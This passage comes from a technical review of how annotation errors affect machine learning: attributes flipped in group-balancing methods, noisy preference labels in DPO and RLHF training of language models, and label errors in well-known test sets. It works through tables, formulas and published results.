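Accuracy on the digits fell by about six points from no shuffling to a full shuffle. On the police stops it fell by only about 1.5 points, because fully shuffled descriptions gave no gain over ordinary training. A straight line through the police results implies that shuffling 2% of the descriptions lowers accuracy by 0.03 points, but a single stop in a test set of 1,000 changes accuracy by 0.1 points. The runs with the least shuffling therefore give little evidence about the shape of the decline, and the slope depends mostly on the runs at 50% and 75%.

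A high R² also doesn't rule out a curve. If the benefit of the descriptions halved with every additional 20% shuffled, more than four-fifths of it would be gone at 50%. A straight line fitted at the same seven levels would still have an R² of 0.92, higher than either measured value. If the benefit halved with every additional 15% shuffled, the R² would be 0.88.

The shape of the decline matters for a team with somewhat careless workers. On the digits, a 20% shuffle would remove 1.2 points of the six-point benefit if the decline is linear, and three points if the benefit halves. The experiment supports the claim that worse descriptions gave lower accuracy in both tasks, but not that the decline is linear.

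### Flipping the attributes

Stromberg and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained its last layer on half of the validation data. Before retraining, they flipped the attribute of each example in that half with a probability between 0% and 20%, but kept the target labels correct. They also discarded examples from the larger groups to make the groups equal in size. They chose their settings on the other half of the validation data, which kept its true attributes. They repeated this for ten random sets of flips, with ten training runs for each.

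The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the coloured-digit task, the model must tell 0–4 from 5–9, and colour indicates the right answer in 90% of the images. The methods in the last two rows use no attribute annotations for retraining. RAD infers which examples are hard from a first classifier's mistakes.

| Attributes flipped | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | Comments |
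|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 73.2% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 68.0% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 80.4% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 65.9% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 81.1% |
| 15% | 81.7% | 64.9% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 81.3% |
| Only target labels balanced | 74.5% | 65.5% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| RAD | 83.5% | 68.5% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 81.6% |

The size of the drop on hair colour is uncertain. These figures come from the revised paper, but in the first version, from February 2024, Stromberg and colleagues reported a fall from 86.0% to 76.4%. The results on sentence pairs changed less between versions. The first version reported 73.1% with correct attributes and 65.5% at 10% flips, with no further decline at higher flip rates.

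Discarding examples at random also makes the result depend on which ones remain. To reduce that variation, Stromberg and colleagues averaged the weights of ten models, each retrained on a different selection. Averaging made the results steadier when the attributes were correct, but accuracy on hair colour still fell from 87.3% to 77.3% when they were wrong. All ten models learn from sets with the same wrong mix of groups, so averaging can't correct the mix.

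### How flips undo the balancing

The damage comes mainly from majority examples that land in the minority group. The theorem in the paper describes a simple case with two equally common target labels and two attribute values. Each label has a small minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and a majority group that makes up $\tfrac{1}{2}-\pi_0$. If annotators flip the attribute with probability $p$, the share of the data that they mark as belonging to each minority group is

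$$m = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\pi_0\right).$$

The trainer balances the groups as marked, so each marked group ends up as a quarter of the data. The true share of each minority group is then

$$\frac{\pi_0}{4}\left(\frac{1-p}{m} + \frac{p}{\tfrac{1}{2}-m}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the minority examples that still have the right mark. The second comes from the minority examples that annotators marked as majority examples and that happened not to be discarded.

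Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and each minority group is 2% of them, or 200. Flipping 5% of the attributes moves 10 examples out of a minority group and 240 into it from the majority group of 4,800. The group marked as that minority now has 430 examples, of which 190 belong there. The trainer keeps all 430 and cuts the other marked groups to the same size. Each real minority group should make up 25% of the balanced training set but makes up only 11.1%.

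The last column of the next table shows the worst-group accuracy that the researchers' formula gives for the values in their simulated example, which has these group sizes.

| Attributes flipped | Marked as each minority group | Of these, real | True share after balancing | Worst-group accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 430 | 190 | 11.1% | 97.4% |
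| 10% | 660 | 180 | 6.9% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 1,120 | 160 | 3.8% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 2% | 46.4% |

When 50% of the attribute labels are wrong, the minority groups are back to their original 2% and the balancing has no effect. Stromberg and colleagues proved that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the error rate $p$ rises, until it equals that of ordinary training at 50%. The same holds if the trainer gives small groups more weight instead of discarding examples from large ones. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear classifier and groups that all have the same spread.

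The share of minority examples falls fastest at the start, but accuracy in the simulated example holds up at first and then drops. The reason is in the accuracy formula. Let $d_y$ be the distance between the two target labels in the network's features and $d_a$ the distance between the two attribute values, both measured in units of the spread within a group. With minority groups of share $\pi$, worst-group accuracy is

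$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_y^2 - k\,d_a^2}{2\sqrt{d_y^2 + k^2 d_a^2}}\right), \qquad k = \frac{1-4\pi}{1+2\pi(1-2\pi)\,d_a^2},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. The number $k$ measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute. It is zero when the groups are balanced, and accuracy is then $\Phi(d_y/2)$.

In the simulated data, when the groups are balanced, the average minority example lies more than two standard deviations from the dividing line on the correct side, so a small shift of the line changes few answers. On the sentence pairs, 73.2% accuracy corresponds to a distance of only 0.6 standard deviations, and many examples lie close enough to the line for a small shift to change their answers.

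The formula can reproduce the sentence-pair curve fairly well. For this comparison, $d_y$ and $d_a$ are set to give 73.2% with correct attributes and 65.4% with ordinary training, and the minority is 2.2% of its target label, as it is for the rarest group in the data. The formula then gives 68.1% at 5% flips, 66.8% at 10% and 65.9% at 20%, compared with measured values of 68.0%, 65.9% and 65.3%. The agreement is partly luck, since the sentence pairs have three target labels and their groups are not equally rare, but the theory does predict a steep early fall followed by a plateau for a hard task with a very rare group.

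### Why hair colour declines slowly and Waterbirds not at all

Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in the hair-colour validation data, while the rarest sentence pairs make up a smaller share of their target label. At 5% flips, 55% of the people marked as blond men are men, but only 30% of the pairs marked as "second sentence follows, with a negation word" contain a negation word. Rarity doesn't fully explain why the hair-colour model keeps more of its benefit from the attributes. At 20% flips, only 20% of the people marked as blond men are men, which is close to the 17% for the sentence pairs at 10% flips. At those flip rates, the hair-colour model keeps more than a third of its benefit, while the sentence-pair model has lost almost all of it.

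That benefit is smaller than it first appears, because balancing only blond against dark hair when retraining the last layer already raises accuracy on blond men from 44.3% to 74.5%. Even if annotators chose the sex at random, each marked group would still contain people of one hair colour, so balancing the groups would still balance hair colour. Accurate sex labels therefore add 11.6 points. Flipping 20% of them removes 7.2 of those points in the revised results and more in the first version.

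The comments are an extreme case of this. The whole accuracy gain there comes from balancing the target labels, so wrong attributes don't reduce it.

Waterbirds is unaffected for another reason. Its retraining images already have as many of each kind of bird on land as on water. If there are 100 waterbirds on each background and annotators mark the wrong background for a fifth of each group, each marked group still has 100 birds, 20 of them from the other background. Half of the waterbirds will still be on land however the trainer balances the marked groups. In the theorem, this is the case $\pi_0$ = 25%, where the true share after balancing is 25% for every $p$.

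The flat line therefore comes from how the benchmark was built. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test data, because random splits would have left too few birds in the small groups to measure accuracy well. They could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. They warn that an ordinary project would instead split off part of its skewed data, and wrong attributes would then do harm.

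### Shuffles and flips on one scale

Part of the difference between the two experiments comes from where the attribute is rare. About a tenth of the training images of each digit were upside down, so shuffling doesn't enlarge the group marked "rotated", and the share of that group marked correctly falls linearly as more marks are shuffled.

Sex in the hair-colour data is different, because men are 43% of the people in the validation images but only 6% of the blond ones. Shuffling 20% of the annotations across the whole dataset would mark about 8.5% of the blond women as male, and only 40% of the people marked as blond men would be men. A partial shuffle here does much the same damage as random flips. In the theorem's setting, where the two attribute values are equally common, shuffling a share $s$ of the annotations is exactly the same as flipping $s/2$, so the table's 5%, 10% and 20% flips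 are equivalent to shuffles of 10%, 20% and 40%.

The linear trend that Srivastava and colleagues found on digits may therefore not hold for data such as the celebrity photographs. Spurious correlations typically involve an attribute that is common overall but rare for one target label, and in that case a small amount of shuffling contaminates the rare group most.

### When annotations become worse than none

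RAD uses no attribute annotations for training, so comparing it with group balancing shows how many flipped annotations it takes for group balancing to become less accurate. On hair colour, RAD scores 83.5%, and group balancing scores higher at 5% flips but lower at 10%. On the sentence pairs, the two score about the same at 5%, and on the coloured digits group balancing falls below RAD between 10% and 15%. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that teams that doubt their attribute annotations should ignore them when training the model.

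They suspect that real error rates are often above these points, citing a study in which up to 40% of people's image labels were wrong. But that study was about target labels, and judging whether a bird stands on land or whether a text contains the word "never" should be easier than choosing from a long list of classes. The advice also assumes that the team has some clean annotations, which RAD needs for choosing its settings.

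Annotators may also make more errors in one direction than the other, and the direction matters a great deal. In the example with 10,000 examples, suppose annotators miss a quarter of each minority group but never mark a majority example as minority. The marked group then has 150 members, all real, and balancing works almost perfectly, though with less data. If they miss none but wrongly mark 5% of the majority, each minority group makes up only 11.4% of the data after balancing. A requester who plans to balance groups with the annotations should therefore tell workers to mark the rarer value only when they are sure. The direction of the errors may also explain why the attribute predictor of Nam and colleagues could misjudge about a quarter of the blond men and still lose less than two points.

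### A stand-in for the right attribute

Annotators may also record the wrong attribute. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on hair colour by giving group DRO five other attributes in place of each person's sex: whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four distractors (glasses, a smile, a double chin and an oval face). These five yes-or-no attributes and the two hair colours make 64 groups, and group DRO minimised the loss on the worst of them.

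With the stand-in attribute, the lowest accuracy among the original four groups of hair colour and sex was 78.9%. It was 86.7% when group DRO had the right attribute, and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty on large parameter values. The stand-in therefore kept 84% of the right attribute's gain over ordinary training, although it scattered the 1,387 blond men in the training data over many small groups.

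Lipstick probably works as a proxy for gender because few men in the photographs are likely to wear it, so its errors mostly go in one direction. Nearly all the blond men, who are the hard group, should be grouped together as people without lipstick. Some blond women are grouped with them, which dilutes the hard group but doesn't split it.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from lipstick. Ordinary training does particularly badly on blond men under a strong penalty, and it reached 47.8% with the best settings. Each of the 64 groups also had a single hair colour, so the method could raise the weight of blond people whatever the attributes meant. Sagawa and colleagues report no run with randomly chosen attributes, which would have separated this effect from the value of lipstick. They also changed the main attribute and added the distractors at the same time, so it is unknown how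 much each change reduced accuracy.

### The two worst cases

A model trained on fully shuffled target labels scores at chance, as the networks trained on random labels did. Chance is about 10% for ten digits. Shuffling all the hidden attributes instead gives accuracy close to that of ordinary training, as it did on the upside-down digits. The target labels are still correct, and the attributes only determine which examples get extra weight, so shuffling them makes training less efficient but doesn't train the model on wrong answers.

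A model trained on yes-or-no labels that are all wrong learns to give the wrong answer every time, but reversing every land or water annotation doesn't harm balancing. The groups still contain the same birds, under swapped names. Attribute annotations are least useful for balancing when they are right exactly half the time. In the formula for the true share after balancing, a flip rate of 80% gives the same 3.8% as a flip rate of 20%, and a rate of 100% gives the full 25%.

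Flipped target labels also do more harm at moderate rates. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped training labels in two of the same datasets and gave group DRO the correct attributes throughout.

| Target labels flipped | Hair colour, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
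| 10% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

Flipping 10% of the hair-colour labels lowered accuracy by 22 points. Flipping the attribute at the same rate lowered it by 3 points in the revised results of Stromberg and colleagues and by 7 in their first version. The kind of error is not the only cause of the gap, because group DRO trained the whole network and Stromberg and colleagues retrained only the last layer. But the group sizes explain why the gap should be large. Flipping 10% of the hair colours in the training data puts about 6,700 dark-haired men into the group marked "blond men" alongside about 1,250 real ones, so 84% of the labels in the group that gets the most weight are false. Flipping 10% of the sexes instead adds about 2,300 blond women, who dilute the group but still have the correct hair-colour label.

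At 20% label flips on Waterbirds, group DRO scored 54.3%, below the 62.6% that Jo and colleagues list for ordinary training on the original labels. Their own method compares each training image with a small set of validation images from the hard groups, which have correct labels and attributes. It gives more weight to training images that resemble validation images with the same label, and doesn't use the loss to choose examples. A landbird in a forest with the false label "waterbird" doesn't look much like a real waterbird in a forest, so it gets little weight. With 30% of the labels flipped, this method reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on hair colour.

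Label errors can also push worst-group accuracy well below chance if they all fall on the hard group. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only for birds on the unusual background and tested the method that corrects each label by its nearest neighbours. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped and 7.5% with 60% flipped, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

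## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

Annotators help to train language models by reading two responses to the same request and choosing the better one. Researchers call this choice a preference label. Because there are only two options, a wrong choice is always a flip, so much of the theory of flipped class labels carries over. But wrong preferences are harder to identify than wrong hair-colour labels, because there is often no correct answer to compare them with.

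### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Preference labels usually come in after that, and developers use them in one of two ways. In the first, they train a separate reward model that gives every answer a score $r$. If the annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

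which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the reward model. It uses the same loss but computes the score from the language model itself, as

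$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the current model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's. An answer's score goes up when it becomes more likely than it was at the start.

Both methods rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $P$ is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, then

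$$P = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A 90% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9 = 2.20, and an even split to a gap of zero.

### What a flip does to the reward gap

Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the pair. By the same sum as for the customs official's search results, the observed share of labels for A is

$$\tilde{P} = P(1-\eta) + (1-P)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)P.$$

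With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for answer A appears as 74%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Answer A still has the higher reward, as it does for any flip rate $\eta$ below one half. As with class labels, flips increase the amount of data needed, in line with the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule.

| Annotators who prefer A | True gap | Gap with 20% flips | Gap with 40% flips |
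|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones. With 20% flips, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no gap can look larger than ln 4 = 1.39. This can reverse the ranking of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose 99% of people prefer A to C, 90% prefer B to D, and 90% prefer D to C. The true scores put A 4.60 above C and B 4.39 above C, so A is the best answer. After 20% flips, A seems to be only 1.35 above C, while B seems to be 2.09 above C. A reward model fitted to these three comparisons would rank B first, and more labels of the same kind would not correct the error.

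A smaller gap also changes the language model less. With $\beta$ = 0.5, fully successful DPO training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{2.20/0.5}$, or about 81. With 20% of the labels flipped, the factor is about 8.

Anyone who knows $\eta$ can undo the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived the formula. If $g$ is the observed gap and $a = \eta/(1-\eta)$, the true gap is

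$$\ln\frac{e^{g} - a}{1 - a\,e^{g}}.$$

For $g$ = 1.05 and $a$ = 0.25, this recovers 2.20. They built the correction into the loss, which becomes $-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the model currently scores the preferred answer above the other. The ordinary loss has its largest gradient on pairs where the model strongly contradicts the label, but the corrected loss has almost no gradient there, because those labels are probably flipped.

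### Random flips in experiments

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of flipped preference labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. Human preferences have no known correct answers to check against, so they trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model labelled the better answer in pairs of them. The researchers flipped between 5% and 50% of these labels before DPO training. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

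Below 30% noise, another ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract mentions only the larger loss, and later papers repeat it without the condition that noise be above 40%, where the data are already close to useless. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost more often than it won.

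Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise. One flipped every pair's label with the same probability. The other two flipped labels mostly on pairs with similar scores, where people also tend to make mistakes. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. With each kind, the better answer was still the more likely label for every pair, so none of them imitated a mistake that annotators share. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that human errors in class labels usually do more harm than random ones.

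The researchers also tested two remedies. Increasing the penalty on drifting from the starting model did not help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because flipped labels already make the model learn too little. Discarding pairs with similar scores improved the win rate at every noise level for the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs, even though the best threshold removed more than half of the data. It did not help with uniform flips. The researchers chose which pairs to discard using the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which a real team would not have.

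Wang and colleagues flipped labels uniformly in two human-labelled datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. GPT-5 judged each trained model's answers against those of its starting model. The first three columns of figures show win rates for ordinary DPO, and the last shows win rates for DPO with the corrected loss.

| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | 40% flips, corrected |
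|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 71.3% |

Ordinary DPO lost between 5 and 9 points when 20% of the preference labels were flipped, and between 16 and 19 when 40% were flipped. Using the labels to train a reward model instead led to losses of 2 to 8 points and 10 to 20 points, respectively. These flips were in addition to any errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would make 44% wrong, since some flips would correct existing errors.

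The corrected loss also outperformed ordinary DPO by 5 to 14 points without added flips. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it removes noise already present in the data. That may be part of the reason, but ordinary DPO has other weaknesses. IPO, a well-known variant that makes no allowance for wrong labels, reached 86.5% with Llama on the summaries, slightly more than the corrected loss's 86.3%.

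### Flips that depend on the answers

Annotators do not make mistakes uniformly; for instance, they may misjudge long or difficult answers more often than short ones. To imitate this, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a small model to compute a flip score for each pair of answers from features such as their length. They flipped the label of every pair that scored above a cut-off, and adjusted the model so that this flipped a chosen share of the labels, from 10% to 40%. Certain kinds of pairs therefore always had the wrong label.

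The table gives results for a language model with about a billion parameters, trained on dialogues in which the preferred answer is easy to recognise. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs on which the model favoured the better answer. The win rate is again measured against the starting model, with another language model as the judge.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, corrected | Win rate, corrected |
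|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

Ordinary DPO lost 40 points of accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped, though it could in principle have lost almost nothing if the flips had been uniform. The model apparently learned which pairs had reversed labels and reversed its choices on them, much as an image model learns a mistake that every worker makes. The effect on its writing was even larger. The trained model lost to its starting model in about two out of three comparisons when only 10% of the labels were flipped.

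Results on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, were less orderly. As the share of flipped labels rose to 40%, the model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely above chance. Its win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% at 20% flips, then rose to 64.4% at 40%. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and which labels were flipped depended partly on length, so training may have taught the model to write answers of a length the judge favoured.

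The correction estimates a flip probability for each pair, using a simple formula based on the length of the answers. It worked very well here, but the simulated flips came from a formula of the same type, which real mistakes may not follow. With no added flips, the corrected method's win rate was 1.7 points higher than ordinary DPO's on the dialogues and slightly lower on UltraFeedback.

### A model that overrules its annotators

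A trained reward model might be able to find wrong human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two large sets of human comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label that the model disagreed with. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20% of the labels in a set of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran DPO on the original set and on the altered set, and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the resulting models with the starting model on 4,000 test prompts.

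| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Disputed labels flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts, but the 0.8 points on the summaries could easily be. The researchers concluded that flipping corrected more wrong labels than it introduced. But overruling the annotators could raise the win rate even if none of them had made a mistake. Suppose 75% of people prefer A on every pair, and the other 25% prefer B. Flipping the minority's labels makes every label match the majority's taste, so a judge who shares that taste will prefer the trained model's outputs.

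The researchers then used the altered labels as the ground truth for their main experiment. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and simulated human annotators checked the ones it had probably got wrong. Checking 6% of HH-RLHF this way led to a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 52.5% when the annotators checked the same number of random pairs. This supports having people check doubtful pairs, though the simulated annotators were more consistent than people are, since a reward model had already settled every disputed label.

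There is also a limit to how well any method can find individual flips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, considered someone who knows the true reward gap $d$ and has one label, which is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Even without a mistake, a label can favor the less popular answer, and the chance of this equals the share of people who prefer that answer. It is 10% for a pair that people split 90 to 10, and 40% for a pair that they split 60 to 40. For close pairs, where mistakes are most likely, a single label therefore gives the least evidence of whether a mistake occurred. In an experiment with 20% random flips, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) gave a flipped pair a higher suspicion score than an unflipped one 73% of the time,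 compared with 50% for guessing.

A method can help without identifying every flipped label. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight that drops as the model disagrees more with the label, and a low enough weight reverses the label. In their language-model experiment, the win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than ordinary DPO achieved when trained on labels with no added flips.

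### How noisy real preference data are

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier papers, which ranged from 19% to 37% for crowdworkers' preferences and from 21% to 37% for reward models'. These rates measure disagreement with a reference that may itself be wrong. *PLC-DPO* reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models. If the labels and the reward model had the same error rate and erred independently, each would be wrong only about 13% of the time.

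Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an automatic tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, another human-labelled set, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, in which people rated each answer on a scale. It flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback, while the reward model in the other study disagreed with the labels about four times as often.

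The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the rate of human error. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, so they apparently split each comparison into two single answers, one labelled good and one bad. When an annotator chose between two good answers, the rejected one would be labelled bad, and a tool that assessed it alone could reasonably flag that label even though the annotator had made no mistake.

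The reward model that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained gives another reason to doubt that 39% of the labels were random flips. If they were, a model that had not memorised the flips could match at most 61% of the labels. Theirs matched 75%, though memorisation may account for part of the difference because the model was trained on those labels.

None of these methods can distinguish a careless label from a carefully considered one that most people would not have given. Harvey and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotator did not follow the instructions. By that definition, nobody has measured the error rate of these datasets by comparing them with a model.

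### Disagreement as information

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different things. In their model, a careful label favours response A with probability $P$, the share of the population that prefers A. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, then about 40% of careful labels will favour the long answer.

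A dataset with one label per pair cannot separate real disagreement among annotators from labeling error. Suppose 60% of the labels favor the shorter answer. This would happen if 60% of annotators preferred short answers and no labels were flipped, if 75% preferred them and 30% of the labels were flipped at random, or if everybody preferred them and 40% were flipped. Every combination of flip rate $\eta$ and true share $P$ that makes $\eta + (1-2\eta)P$ equal to 60% fits the data equally well.

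The trained model depends on how the developer interprets a 60% preference for short answers. If the developer takes it at face value, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and the language model still produces some long answers. If the developer corrects for 40% flipped labels, the preference becomes certainty, and the model learns to write only short answers. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise rate does no harm, assuming that one answer in each pair is better beyond doubt. Overestimating it does do harm when people's tastes differ. If 75% of people prefer A and no label is wrong, correcting for 20% flips raises the preference to 92%, and correcting for 25% raises it to certainty. A majority vote also turns the preference into certainty, just as it would erase the non-obese smokers from the heart-disease data.

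The case for overruling the minority is good when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a summary misstates the original post. It is much weaker for questions of tone, length or how cautious an answer should be, because the minority's labels are the only record of what those people want.

Disagreement also makes it hard to check the annotators. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator as someone who tosses a coin and is therefore right half the time, so guessing on 40% of the pairs has the same effect as flipping 20% of the labels. The usual check is to compare an annotator with an expert. But on a pair that people split 60 to 40, a careful annotator would agree with a careful expert only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a guesser would agree 50% of the time. It would take thousands of such pairs to tell the two apart.

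They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead. This test distinguishes people with unusual but settled tastes from people who guess. But a worker who always chooses the longer answer to save time would also pass, and honest people change their minds, as did the annotators who kept only 65% of their labels for persuasion techniques.

Annotators could also indicate how much better one answer is than the other, which an ordinary preference label does not record. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the annotator sees two comparisons and decides which has the clearer winner. Adding these judgements to DPO raised accuracy on test pairs by about eight points over the nearest alternative. The judgements in that test came from scores that language models had given to UltraFeedback answers, so it is not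 yet known whether crowdworkers can make them reliably.

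## When the test labels and group labels are wrong too

In almost all the experiments so far, researchers corrupted only the training data and scored the models on clean test labels. A team that crowdsources its own data seldom has a clean test set. It usually pays one group of workers to annotate everything and then sets some examples aside for testing, so the test set contains the same kinds of mistakes as the training set.

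### How a worse model can score higher

As in a validation set, random mistakes in test labels mostly leave the better model ahead, but mistakes that follow a pattern can put a worse one first. Let $\eta$ be the share of test labels that are wrong, $a$ the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and $h$ the share of mislabelled examples on which the model gives the annotators' wrong answer. Its measured accuracy is

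$$(1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,h.$$

The model's true accuracy has the same form, with $h$ replaced by the share of mislabelled examples that the model gets right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, and compare a model that has picked up the annotators' habits with one that mostly has not.

| | Model with the annotators' habits | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled examples | 846 | 855 |
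| Repeats the annotators' mistake on the other 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gives the true answer on those 100 | 15 | 70 |
| Measured accuracy | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| True accuracy | 86.1% | 92.5% |

The first model scores 5.1 points higher on the uncorrected test labels, although it is 6.4 points worse on the correct ones. A team that corrected its training labels but not its test labels could see the score drop and conclude that the correction had made the model worse.

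### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, a model predicted the labels of examples it had not trained on. They used these predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred another label. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The workers saw the given label and the model's alternative and said whether one, both or neither applied. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it, and 51% of the flagged labels they checked were errors.

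The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It was 0.15% for handwritten digits, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for a collection of quick drawings. These are lower limits, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would put the total near 20%. But another label was clearly right for only 3.2% of the unflagged images, while two labels applied equally well to 9.1%.

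Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test set, but it largely reversed the order on the images where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to 9%.

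They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic errors, and that engineers chose the designs of newer networks partly by their scores on the flawed labels. But the way they found the errors probably exaggerates the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to search ImageNet for label errors, and an image could join the corrected set only if workers preferred that network's answer to the given label. The set therefore excludes errors that ResNet-50 repeated. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and probably its close relative ResNet-18 as well.

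### Language models that were better than their scores

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that correcting labels changed the ranking of models on a full test set. The task was to decide whether a short text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source. Four language models, each with four prompts, relabelled 640 test examples from four datasets. Where their combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They found errors in about 13% of the original labels overall, and in 6% to 21% depending on the dataset.

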